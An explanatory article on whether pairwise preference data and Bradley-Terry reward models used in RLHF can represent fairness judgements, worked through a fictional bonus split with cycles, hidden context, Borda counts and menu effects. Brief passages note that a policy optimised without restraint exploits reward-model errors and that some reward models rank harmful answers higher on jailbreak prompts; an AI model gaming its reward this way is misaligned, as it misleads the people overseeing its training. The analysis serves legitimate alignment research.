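# Can pairwise preference data represent human judgements of fairness?

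## How comparisons become a reward model, and what fairness judgements may depend on

Pairwise preference data record which of two options a person says is better in a stated situation. Statisticians have modelled such data since the 1920s, for subjects as varied as drinks, sounds and moral values. AI developers now use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. People compare answers to the same request, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with that predictor. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers still use preference data to train frontier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists them for the model Claude Opus 5, but doesn't specify how many came from people and how many from other AI systems.

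Some of the answers people compare this way concern fairness, meaning who should get what and why. A reward model trained on their choices gives each answer a single score, which may not be able to represent judgements of fairness.

In a fictional example, an office manager asks an AI assistant how to split a $1,000 bonus between two workers, Dana and Luis. Dana worked most of the hours. Luis earns less and supports a sick parent. The assistant can propose an equal split ($500 each), a split by need ($300 to Dana and $700 to Luis) or a split by effort ($700 to Dana and $300 to Luis). A rater (a person who compares two options or answers and reports which is better or fairer) sees two of these proposals and picks one.

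### From a choice to a training record

The usual reference for the procedure is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The team hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team broke each ranking into all the pairs it contained, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

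Each record holds only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The InstructGPT raters judged answers as a whole, and helpfulness to the user took priority during training, so a record doesn't show whether fairness affected the choice.

Other projects collect more detail and then discard it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work at Anthropic in which raters placed each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not report a tie, and the developers reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training. As Lambert also points out, the "chosen" answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, so both may be bad.

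Forcing a choice also hides two kinds of indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where a person has no strong reason either way, from conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides. A rater who is torn between Luis's need and Dana's effort but picks one leaves the same record as a rater who firmly prefers that option.

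### From records to a score

A reward model, written r(x, y), takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number. Developers usually make it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs this number. They fit it so that preferred answers score higher, which requires a formula relating scores to choices. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) credits it to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and, independently, to Zermelo in 1929.

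The derivation takes two steps. Give each option a positive strength p, and let the probability that option 1 beats option 2 be p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Then write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, p = e^r, and divide top and bottom by p₁. The result is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Suppose the reward model gives the equal split a score of 1, the need split 0.5 and the effort split 0. The formula then predicts that raters choose equal over need 62% of the time, need over effort 62% of the time, and equal over effort 73% of the time. The last figure follows from the other two because the gaps between scores add up. This lets developers predict choices between pairs that no rater saw, which is useful when data is sparse, but it relies on the strong assumption that people's choices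 follow this pattern.

During training, each record gets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. A reward model that scores both answers equally gives that choice a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the penalty drops to 0.13, and if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the penalty rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty as small as possible.

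The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert notes, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero point. Cattelan notes that in paired comparisons generally, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. In the bonus case, no value of r marks the line between a fair split and an unfair one.

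In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. But the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Because they disagreed so often, an accuracy of around 70% alone is not enough to tell whether a single score is too limited to represent their judgements or whether the raters simply differ.

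### From the score to the assistant's behaviour

In the last stage the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its earlier version, because a model that chases the score without restraint will find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the best policy under this trade-off:

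new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant starts out proposing each of the three splits a third of the time, then with the earlier scores and β = 1, it ends up proposing the equal split 51% of the time, the need split 31% and the effort split 19%. With β = 0.25, it proposes them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. With no penalty, it always proposes the equal split. So a modest preference among raters, 62% to 38% for the equal split over the need split, can turn into nearly uniform behaviour.

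Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this by rearranging the formula above so that the language model's own probabilities serve as the score. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it cannot express anything that a single score cannot.

### Transitivity and cycles

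Scores put answers in an order. If the equal split scores above the need split, and the need split above the effort split, the equal split must score above the effort split. Preferences with this property are transitive, meaning that whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is preferred to C. A rater who picks equal over need, need over effort, and effort over equal breaks transitivity with a cycle of three.

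Such a rater isn't necessarily confused. Cattelan remarks that choices can be systematically intransitive when options have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. The rater may prefer the equal split to the need-based split because it avoids prying into private circumstances. They may then prefer the need-based split to the effort-based split mainly because of the sick parent, and the effort-based split to the equal split mainly because of who did the work.

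Answers to the same question vary between people and from one time to the next, so researchers usually state the conditions in terms of probabilities. If raters choose equal over need at least half the time and need over effort at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also choose equal over effort at least half the time. In the same case, strong stochastic transitivity requires the share choosing equal over effort to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares.

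| Equal over need | Need over effort | Equal over effort | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 75% | holds | holds |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | holds | fails |
| 70% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails |

The majority choices in the bottom row form a cycle. The middle row contains no cycle, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce it, because the Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition. The top row is also slightly off, since the formula gives 78% for the remaining pair when the other two are 70% and 60%. Scores fit exactly only when the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of options. Searching only for cycles would therefore miss some of the ways in which judgements depart from a single score.

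A cycle in a dataset can arise in three ways. First, one person may hold the circular preference and would repeat it if asked again; experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. Second, pooling raters who are each consistent can create a cycle. If one rater ranks the splits equal, need, effort, another ranks them need, effort, equal, and a third ranks them effort, equal, need, then two out of three choose equal over need, two out of three choose need over effort, and two out of three choose effort over equal. Third, raters can make mistakes. A rater with a firm ranking who clicks the wrong button on one pair in ten, independently each time, will produce a cycle in 9% of complete sets of three comparisons, and a rater who tosses a coin for each pair will produce one in 25%.

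Whether preference data can contain cycles also depends on how it is collected. Someone who ranks three proposals from best to worst cannot report a cycle, so the pairs that the InstructGPT team took from any one ranking were necessarily transitive. Such data can contain cycles only when developers combine several rankings.

### What else a judgement of fairness may depend on

In a cycle, the judgement of an option depends on which option it is compared with. The formula can't represent this, because r(x, y) takes only the prompt and one answer as inputs. The other option in the pair is one of five things that may influence a rater in the bonus case.

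What a worker did earlier may also matter. Perhaps Luis covered Dana's shifts last winter, or took credit for her work. A rater who cares about reciprocity considers how a person has treated others, and with what intention, when judging how others treat that person. This rater may approve of the $700 for Luis if he covered the shifts and object to it if he took the credit. A single score can represent both judgements if the prompt mentions the history, because x then differs between the two situations. Facts included in the prompt are recorded context. If the rater knows the history but the prompt omits it, the history is hidden context. The dataset then contains opposite verdicts on what looks like the same case, and the fitted score falls somewhere between them.

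Fairness judgements may also depend on the alternatives available. Suppose raters judge the manager after she gives Dana $700 and Luis $300. If the payroll system allowed only that split or $800 and $200, she chose the more even option. If $500 each was possible, she passed over an equal split. The payments are the same in both cases, and only her menu, the set of options she had when she acted, differs. The rater's menu, the set of answers on the screen, need not match the manager's. Again, a score can depend on the manager's menu if the prompt includes it.

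Raters' judgements may also depend on wording. "Luis gets $200 more than an equal share" and "Dana gets $200 less than an equal share" describe the same need split. If raters prefer the split under the first description, they are responding to framing, which is how the facts are presented. A reward model takes text as input, so it can learn to score the two descriptions differently. The developer must then decide which score, if either, reflects what raters think is fair. The instructions and screen layout can influence raters too, but usually do not appear in the prompt. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists the interface, the framing of the comparison and the rater's own culture among the things a reward model compresses into a single number.

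Finally, a rater may care how similar cases turn out. Someone who wants Dana and Luis to come out even over the year will now favour whichever of them received less in the spring. Flanigan and Si describe a standard comparison as a choice between two outputs, y and y′, for one input x. They call an aim inseparable if the better output for x can depend on the decisions made for other inputs. Their examples are three familiar ideas of fairness: egalitarianism (nobody should receive too little in the long run), proportionality (each group should receive its due share of the benefits) and equal treatment (comparable people should get comparable outcomes). Listing past bonuses in the prompt only partly helps, because the rater's aim also covers bonuses that the assistant has yet to decide.

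### Three questions for the evidence

These dependences call for different remedies, so it helps to separate three questions. The first is what a single score per answer can express. The score can depend on anything in the prompt, including past conduct, menus and wording, but it must rank the answers to a given prompt in a single order.

A general pairwise model can express more from the same comparisons. It takes the prompt and both answers together and predicts the winner. Because it does not give each answer its own score, it can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When there is a cycle, there may be no best answer to aim for. Raheja and Pochhi describe one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers win at least as often as they lose against those of any other policy.

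Some information is missing from any set of pairwise comparisons, so developers can't recover it by fitting a more flexible model. This includes hidden context and the rater's opinion that both splits were unfair. It may also include a concern for how the bonuses even out over the year, if the raters only ever compared one bonus at a time.

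## Mathematical results on what one score can express

The Bradley-Terry model has an exact test of whether one score per option can reproduce a set of choices. The test uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an option wins and the probability that it loses. If raters choose the equal split over the need split 70% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and swapping the two options changes only the sign.

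### When scores fit exactly

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of one option over another equal the gap between their scores. Add up the gaps around the loop from equal to need to effort and back to equal:

(r_equal − r_need) + (r_need − r_effort) + (r_effort − r_equal) = 0

Around any loop of comparisons, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero whatever the scores are. If the log-odds around some loop sum to anything else, no set of scores can produce them.

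*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) proves the converse by constructing the scores. One option is given a score of 0. Every other option is scored by following a chain of compared pairs to it from the first option and adding up the log-odds of each new option over the last. Any two chains to the same option give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop, and the log-odds around a loop sum to zero. The proof assumes that a chain of comparisons connects all the options and that no option beats another every time, since a 100% win rate has infinite log-odds.

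Strang and colleagues call such data "arbitrage free", because nobody could expect to profit by betting on results that go around a loop in one direction. For the three splits, the sequence "equal beats need, need beats effort, effort beats equal" is as likely as the same sequence with every result reversed. In a cycle where each option beats the next 70% of the time, the first sequence has a probability of 34.3% and the reversed one 2.7%.

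According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), if raters have compared every pair, checking loops of three is enough to tell whether any set of scores fits the data. This check is not enough when some pairs are missing. For example, suppose raters compare four proposals only in a ring, and each proposal beats the next 70% of the time. No scores fit these data, even though there is no loop of three to check.

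Counting free parameters shows how restrictive the condition is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the choice percentages for n options have n(n−1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair. The scores have only n−1, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted percentages unchanged.

| Options | Pairs | Free scores | Difference |
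|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

The last column gives the number of independent ways the data can contain cyclic structure. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, divide any set of log-odds into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic part, which has (n−1)(n−2)/2 dimensions. This count doesn't measure how large the cyclic part is in real data. When n = 100, for example, it could be close to zero in all 4,851 dimensions.

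Percentages from a limited number of raters will almost never satisfy the condition exactly, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Suppose 100 raters judge each pair and choose equal over need 70% of the time, need over effort 60% and equal over effort 75%. The log-odds around the loop add up to 0.15, but the standard error from sampling is about 0.38, so the difference from zero could easily be due to chance. If raters instead chose equal over need, need over effort and effort over equal, each 70% of the time, the sum would be 2.54, nearly seven standard errors from zero.

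### What training recovers when no scores fit

Training produces scores even when none fit exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows which scores it produces. The paper splits the average penalty into two parts. The first would remain even if the true percentages were known, because individual choices vary. The second is the extra penalty for predicting the wrong percentages, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training can reduce only the second part, so with enough data it finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true percentages by this measure.

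If raters choose equal over need, need over effort, and effort over equal, each 70% of the time, and the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives every split the same score. The score gaps around this cycle must sum to zero, so widening one gap towards 0.85, the value that would predict 70%, forces another to shrink. This raises the penalty (log loss) on the second pair faster than it lowers it on the first. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with an average log loss of 0.693. Predicting the true percentages would reduce the loss to 0.611.

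Training on these equal scores multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor, so the assistant keeps proposing the three splits in the same proportions as before. The reward model would have been the same if raters had tossed a coin for every pair.

The result also depends on how often the developers collect each pair. If raters compare effort with equal only a tenth as often as the other two pairs, the best fit ranks the equal split highest. It predicts that raters choose equal over need 65% of the time, need over effort 65%, and equal over effort 78%, but they actually choose equal over effort only 30% of the time. If raters compared a different pair less often instead, a different split would rank highest, even though no one's opinion had changed.

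A single score can also fail when there is no cycle. Suppose raters choose equal over need 60% of the time, need over effort 60%, and equal over effort 95%. These figures satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But odds of 1.5 to 1 on each of the first two pairs imply odds of 2.25 to 1 on the last pair, or 69%. The raters' odds on that pair are 19 to 1. No scores can match all three figures, so training produces a compromise between them.

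| | Equal over need | Need over effort | Equal over effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Scores that match the first two pairs | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Best fit to all three pairs | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Score part of the log-odds | 75% | 75% | 90% |

The best fit has a log loss of 0.548, compared with an attainable 0.515. It ranks the splits correctly but overstates the two narrow preferences and understates the strong one. These errors affect the assistant's new behaviour because its formula uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the splits.

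The bottom row comes from splitting the log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part. For three options, the score part is found by dividing the sum of the log-odds around the loop by three and subtracting the result from each. Ordinary training gives a different answer because, as Okahara and colleagues explain, a fit to win-loss records measures closeness after the logistic function has turned scores into probabilities. Even collecting every pair equally often doesn't guarantee that training recovers the score part.

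### Context in the prompt and the rival answer

A reward model can still use context recorded in the prompt, such as whether Luis covered Dana's shifts or took credit for her work, because the score r(x, y) can change with the prompt x. Raters compare answers only within a prompt, so no loop of comparisons includes answers from both situations, and the zero-sum condition applies to each situation separately.

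The prompt can also record who makes a decision and how. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. A rater may approve of $700 for Luis when Dana proposes it but object when Luis proposes it himself. A score can represent this difference if the proposer's name is in x, but developers still need enough examples for the reward model to learn it.

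Another result from Pukdee and colleagues helps explain why the rival answer is harder to accommodate. A program could generate comparison records for one prompt by drawing each winning answer from one distribution and, independently, each losing answer from another. The choice percentages in its records would always fit the Bradley-Terry model, and for any set of percentages that fits the model, some program of this kind could reproduce it. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Such a program cannot make the equal split do well specifically against the need split, because it draws winners and losers independently.

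People may well judge the two together. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose that people comparing two items attend mainly to the features on which the items differ most. A rater might give the three bonus splits these marks:

| | Respects privacy | Meets need | Rewards effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Need | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
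| Effort | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A rater who goes by total marks ranks effort first, equal second and need third. Suppose the rater instead compares each pair only on the feature where the two options' marks differ most. Then equal beats need on privacy, need beats effort on need, and effort beats equal on effort. These preferences form a cycle, even though the marks haven't changed.

Bower and Balzano give a milder example from real data, in which people judged which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. People chose district A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67%, and A over C 70%. These choices don't form a cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity would require 100% for A over C. Bower and Balzano's explanation is that how far the outline bends inwards stands out when people compare A with either of the others, whereas B and C look alike, so people have to weigh all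 the features. The example shows that a single score can fail to represent a simple visual judgement, but not how often this happens with judgements of fairness.

A model can avoid this problem by treating the other answer in the pair as part of the context, so that an answer's score depends on what it is compared with. General pairwise models achieve the same effect directly. For example, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) replaces the difference between two scores with a table that has a value for each pair.

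### Effects that need a third option

Sometimes a choice depends on an option other than the two being compared. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives the standard example, which *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes in full. A guest at dinner can take the last apple from the basket or take nothing. She would like the apple but takes nothing, to be polite. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

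Her choices violate a common requirement of rational choice, that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Sen sees nothing inconsistent in her behaviour. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Suppose a researcher offers the guest only two options at a time. She takes nothing when the alternative is the first apple, and also when it is the second. If she has to take one of the two apples, she doesn't care which. These choices contain no cycle, and a score of 1 for taking nothing and 0 for each apple matches them all. But when all three options are available, she takes an apple, even though taking nothing has the highest score.

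A guest who dislikes apples would make the same choices as the polite guest in every pair, but she would still take nothing when all three options are available. A general pairwise model cannot distinguish the two guests, since it learns only from the pairs. To see the difference, a researcher must offer larger menus, ask for reasons or describe the full basket in the prompt.

The same applies to the bonus. Suppose a rater finds the need split acceptable only when a proposal more generous to Luis is also offered. If the screen always shows two answers, the rater never chooses with all three in view.

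Bossert and Suzumura show how the polite guest's choices can fit an ordinary ranking. They add a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that a norm rules out on that menu. The guest then takes the best option that the norm permits. She always prefers taking an apple to taking nothing, but the norm forbids taking the apple only when it is the last one. An assistant built this way would need one score plus a separate set of rules about menus. The developer would already need to know the rules, because the pairs can't be used to tell whether a norm or a preference produced a choice.

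### Near-duplicate answers

The Bradley-Terry formula extends to menus of more than two options. The probability of choosing an option is then e^r for that option divided by the sum of e^r over everything on the menu. This version assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is available. Fang and colleagues trace the assumption to Luce's choice axiom of 1959.

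Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any message has near-equivalents. Suppose people guess someone's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally popular guesses. The formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If "feline" is added as an option with the same score, the formula gives each word 1/3, even though adding a synonym for "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

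The error can reverse a majority. In a version of the thought experiment for the bonus case, 60% of raters favour the equal split and 40% the need split. Each menu contains two wordings of the equal split and one of the need split. Supporters of the equal split divide their choices evenly between its two wordings, so each wording gets 30% and the need split gets 40%. The fitted score for the need split is therefore higher than the score for either wording of the equal split by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. An assistant that chooses the highest-scoring option will propose the need split, even though most raters favour the equal split. With only one wording of each on the menu, the equal split would have scored higher.

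Xu and colleagues also tested this on a working reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The language model GPT-4 simulated the raters and chose its own more informative answers over GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly when each training menu contained one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-3.5 answer, but below 50% when each menu contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

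Standard reward models and DPO avoid this failure when every menu contains two answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert larger menus into pairs, but whether this works depends on what the raters report. If raters name only their favourite, it is recorded as beating every other answer on the menu. In the bonus example, the need split then beats each wording of the equal split by 40 records to 30, and the error remains. If raters rank all three answers, supporters of the equal split place both its wordings above the need split, so each wording beats it in 60% of comparisons. The InstructGPT team collected full rankings, which protects against this error.

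Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) use the language model's own probability of an answer as its score. Suppose the equal split can be worded in 10 ways and the need split in 100, and 60% of raters still prefer the equal split. Inclusive learning makes each wording of the equal split 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the need split. But the need split has ten times as many wordings, so the model proposes the equal split only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour longer answers, since a long message can usually be reworded in more ways. DPO compares the model's probability of an answer with the probability its earlier version gave, so the number of wordings largely cancels out.

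### Redescribing the options

One reply to the examples of the polite guest and the cyclic raters is that the options need fuller descriptions. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another behind. Someone can consistently prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple, but prefer taking an apple to taking nothing when another would be left.

Bossert and Suzumura discuss another of Sen's examples in these terms. A person accepts an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The larger menu reveals that people use cocaine at the house, so tea there is a different outcome from tea at a house presumably free of it. An ordinary ranking can place staying at home between these two outcomes.

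The same method removes any cycle. "The equal split" becomes two options, "the equal split, having refused the need split" and "the equal split, having refused the effort split". Dividing the other two splits in the same way gives six options in total. Each appears in only one comparison, so no loop remains. Scores can then reproduce the 70% cycle exactly if each winning description scores 0.85 higher than the one it beats.

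But the scores could have reproduced any other percentages too. With n original options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and after redescription each has its own adjustable gap, so there are as many free parameters as percentages to explain. Unless something limits redescription, no set of choices could violate transitivity, and the claim that people's preferences are transitive can't be tested. The scores also lose their practical value, because the gap for one pair doesn't help predict choices on a pair that raters haven't seen.

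The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest has a reason to distinguish the last apple from an apple with another beside it, because taking the last one is rude, but the colour of the fruit basket presumably gives no such reason. To apply this to the equal split, someone has to decide whether a split that turns down Luis's need is a different outcome from one that turns down Dana's claim to be paid for her effort. The choices themselves cannot settle this and, as Sen argued, their consistency depends on something outside them. In a reward model, developers make part of this decision when they choose which facts to include in the prompt.

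Another reply is that the cycle is not a fault, because in some choices the value of what a person picks depends on what they turn down. The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers equal to need, need to effort, and effort to equal would pay a dollar for each swap around the loop and end up with the split they started with, three dollars poorer. This objection works only if the equal split is worth the same to that person whichever alternative they have just refused. If its value depends on the refused option, a rater can have a cycle for good reasons.

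## Mathematical results on pooling raters and situations

Developers usually fit scores to percentages that combine many raters and many situations. This pooling can produce a cycle of preferences that no rater holds, and can make raters who agree look divided.

### How consistent raters produce a cycle

The simplest case is the earlier one of three raters who rank the bonus splits in rotated orders:

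| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Equal | Need | Effort |
| Rater 2 | Need | Effort | Equal |
| Rater 3 | Effort | Equal | Need |

Each split beats the next by two to one, and the last beats the first by the same margin. This is the Condorcet paradox from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.08 instead of zero, so no scores can reproduce them, and training gives the three splits equal scores. If the records showed who made each choice, a separate set of scores could still represent each rater's ranking.

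*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even with three raters.

But pooling consistent raters can't produce every cycle. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "equal beats need", "need beats effort" and "effort beats equal". If the same raters judge every pair, the percentages agreeing with each statement therefore add up to at most 200%, a limit the rotated rankings reach. If each split beats the next 70% of the time, the total is 210%, so at least one rater in ten must have given circular answers. The 200% limit still holds if each rater's answers vary at random as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so a total well above it is evidence that some individuals' preferences are circular.

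The table could also describe a single person, if its rows are three considerations instead of three raters and the person chooses whichever split wins on more of them. This person will always choose equal over need, need over effort, and effort over equal. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) build a model of this kind with random variation and show that three considerations are enough to reproduce any pairwise choice percentages for three options.

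### Opposite judgements in different situations

Now suppose raters choose only between the equal split and the effort split, which gives Dana $700 and Luis $300. In half the cases Luis had covered Dana's shifts, and 90% of raters choose the equal split. In the other half he had refused to cover them, and only 20% choose it. If the prompt omits this history, all the cases look the same, and 55% of the choices favour the equal split. The reward model then scores the equal split 0.2 higher than the effort split. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring answer proposes the equal split in both situations, even though 80% of raters choose the effort split when Luis had refused.

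If the prompt includes the history, the reward model can learn to score the equal split 2.2 higher in one situation and 1.4 lower in the other. The assistant then proposes the split that most raters favour in each situation, and on average 85% of raters agree with it, up from 55%.

A general pairwise model wouldn't solve this problem. Without the history, its data contain one pair with one percentage, so it also predicts 55%. The recommendation depends on the mix of cases too. If Luis had helped in fewer than 43% of them, the assistant would propose the effort split every time.

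It is hard to tell from the records that anything is missing. The reward model's average log loss is 0.688, close to the 0.693 it would get if raters chose at random. With the history included, the loss would fall to 0.413. The raters have strong views that depend on what Luis did, but a developer who saw only the pooled data might conclude that they have no clear view.

The general theory of this problem starts with Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They write the value a rater places on an option, called its utility, as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The context can be a fact about the situation, the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or a passing error of judgement, so the same mathematics covers both pooled situations and pooled raters.

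They also studied a real dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models didn't show which criterion the rater had used. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which answers raters found helpful.

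Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the judgement. Judging answers by the low end of this range reduced the 25% figure to 20% in one version and 13% in another. In the bonus case, the developer could see from a wide range that raters' judgements conflict, but the assistant couldn't use it to work out which workers had helped.

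### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count if developers sample every pair equally often and have enough data. An option's Borda count is the average percentage of the time it beats the other options.

This is because training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. In the earlier example, raters chose equal over need 60% of the time and equal over effort 95% of the time. The fitted scores predicted 70% and 85%, so the actual and predicted figures both add up to 155%. An option's predicted wins increase with its score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

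This order can differ from both the majority's choice and the order by average utility. Suppose 60% of raters rank the equal split first, the need split second and the effort split third, while the other 40% rank need first, effort second and equal third. The equal split beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The need split beats the equal split 40% of the time and the effort split every time, so its Borda count is (40% + 100%)/2, or 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the need split highest, even though a majority prefers the equal split to either alternative.

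Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the raters value each split. Two sets of utilities fit the same rankings:

| | Equal | Need | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Case 1:** 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Case 1:** average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| **Case 2:** 60% of raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Case 2:** 40% of raters | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 2:** average | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

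In case 1, the need split has the highest average utility, so the reward model correctly ranks it first. In case 2, the need split has half the average utility of the equal split. If raters always choose the split they value more, both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method can tell the cases apart, however much data it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for choices that follow utilities without error.

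Borda count and average utility give the same order when hidden context acts like random noise that affects each option independently and in the same way. A worker's past conduct does not meet this condition, because it makes particular splits look fairer or less fair.

The Borda count uses an option's position in each rater's ranking but ignores how strongly the rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal. But the researchers also warn that averaging utilities can cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be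 dangerous too.

The Borda result is now a common description of reward training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses it to explain why such training can fail to choose an answer that wins every head-to-head vote. Under a Borda count, adding an option that nobody likes best can also change the order of the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values answer 1 at 6 and answer 2 at 1, while the other values them at 3 and 9. Answer 2 has the higher average and narrowly wins. Adding a third answer, which both types value at 2, puts answer 1 ahead by 0.62 to 0.55 on the Borda count. This happens because users of the first type prefer the third answer to answer 2, while both types prefer answer 1 to the third.

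### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a training method can do when raters disagree. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, users get half the best achievable average utility in the worst case.

The model gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer to a prompt. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by a number s in place of the fitted scores. The number s is the same for all users and sets how reliably their choices follow their utilities. The main bounds assume an unlimited number of users.

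If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For large s, this is about s/2. Gölz and colleagues give the example of users who, choosing between an answer they value at 0 and one they value at 1, pick the first only 1% of the time. Then s is about 4.6 and D about 2.34. The 1% is an assumption, so 2.34 isn't an estimate for any real group of raters.

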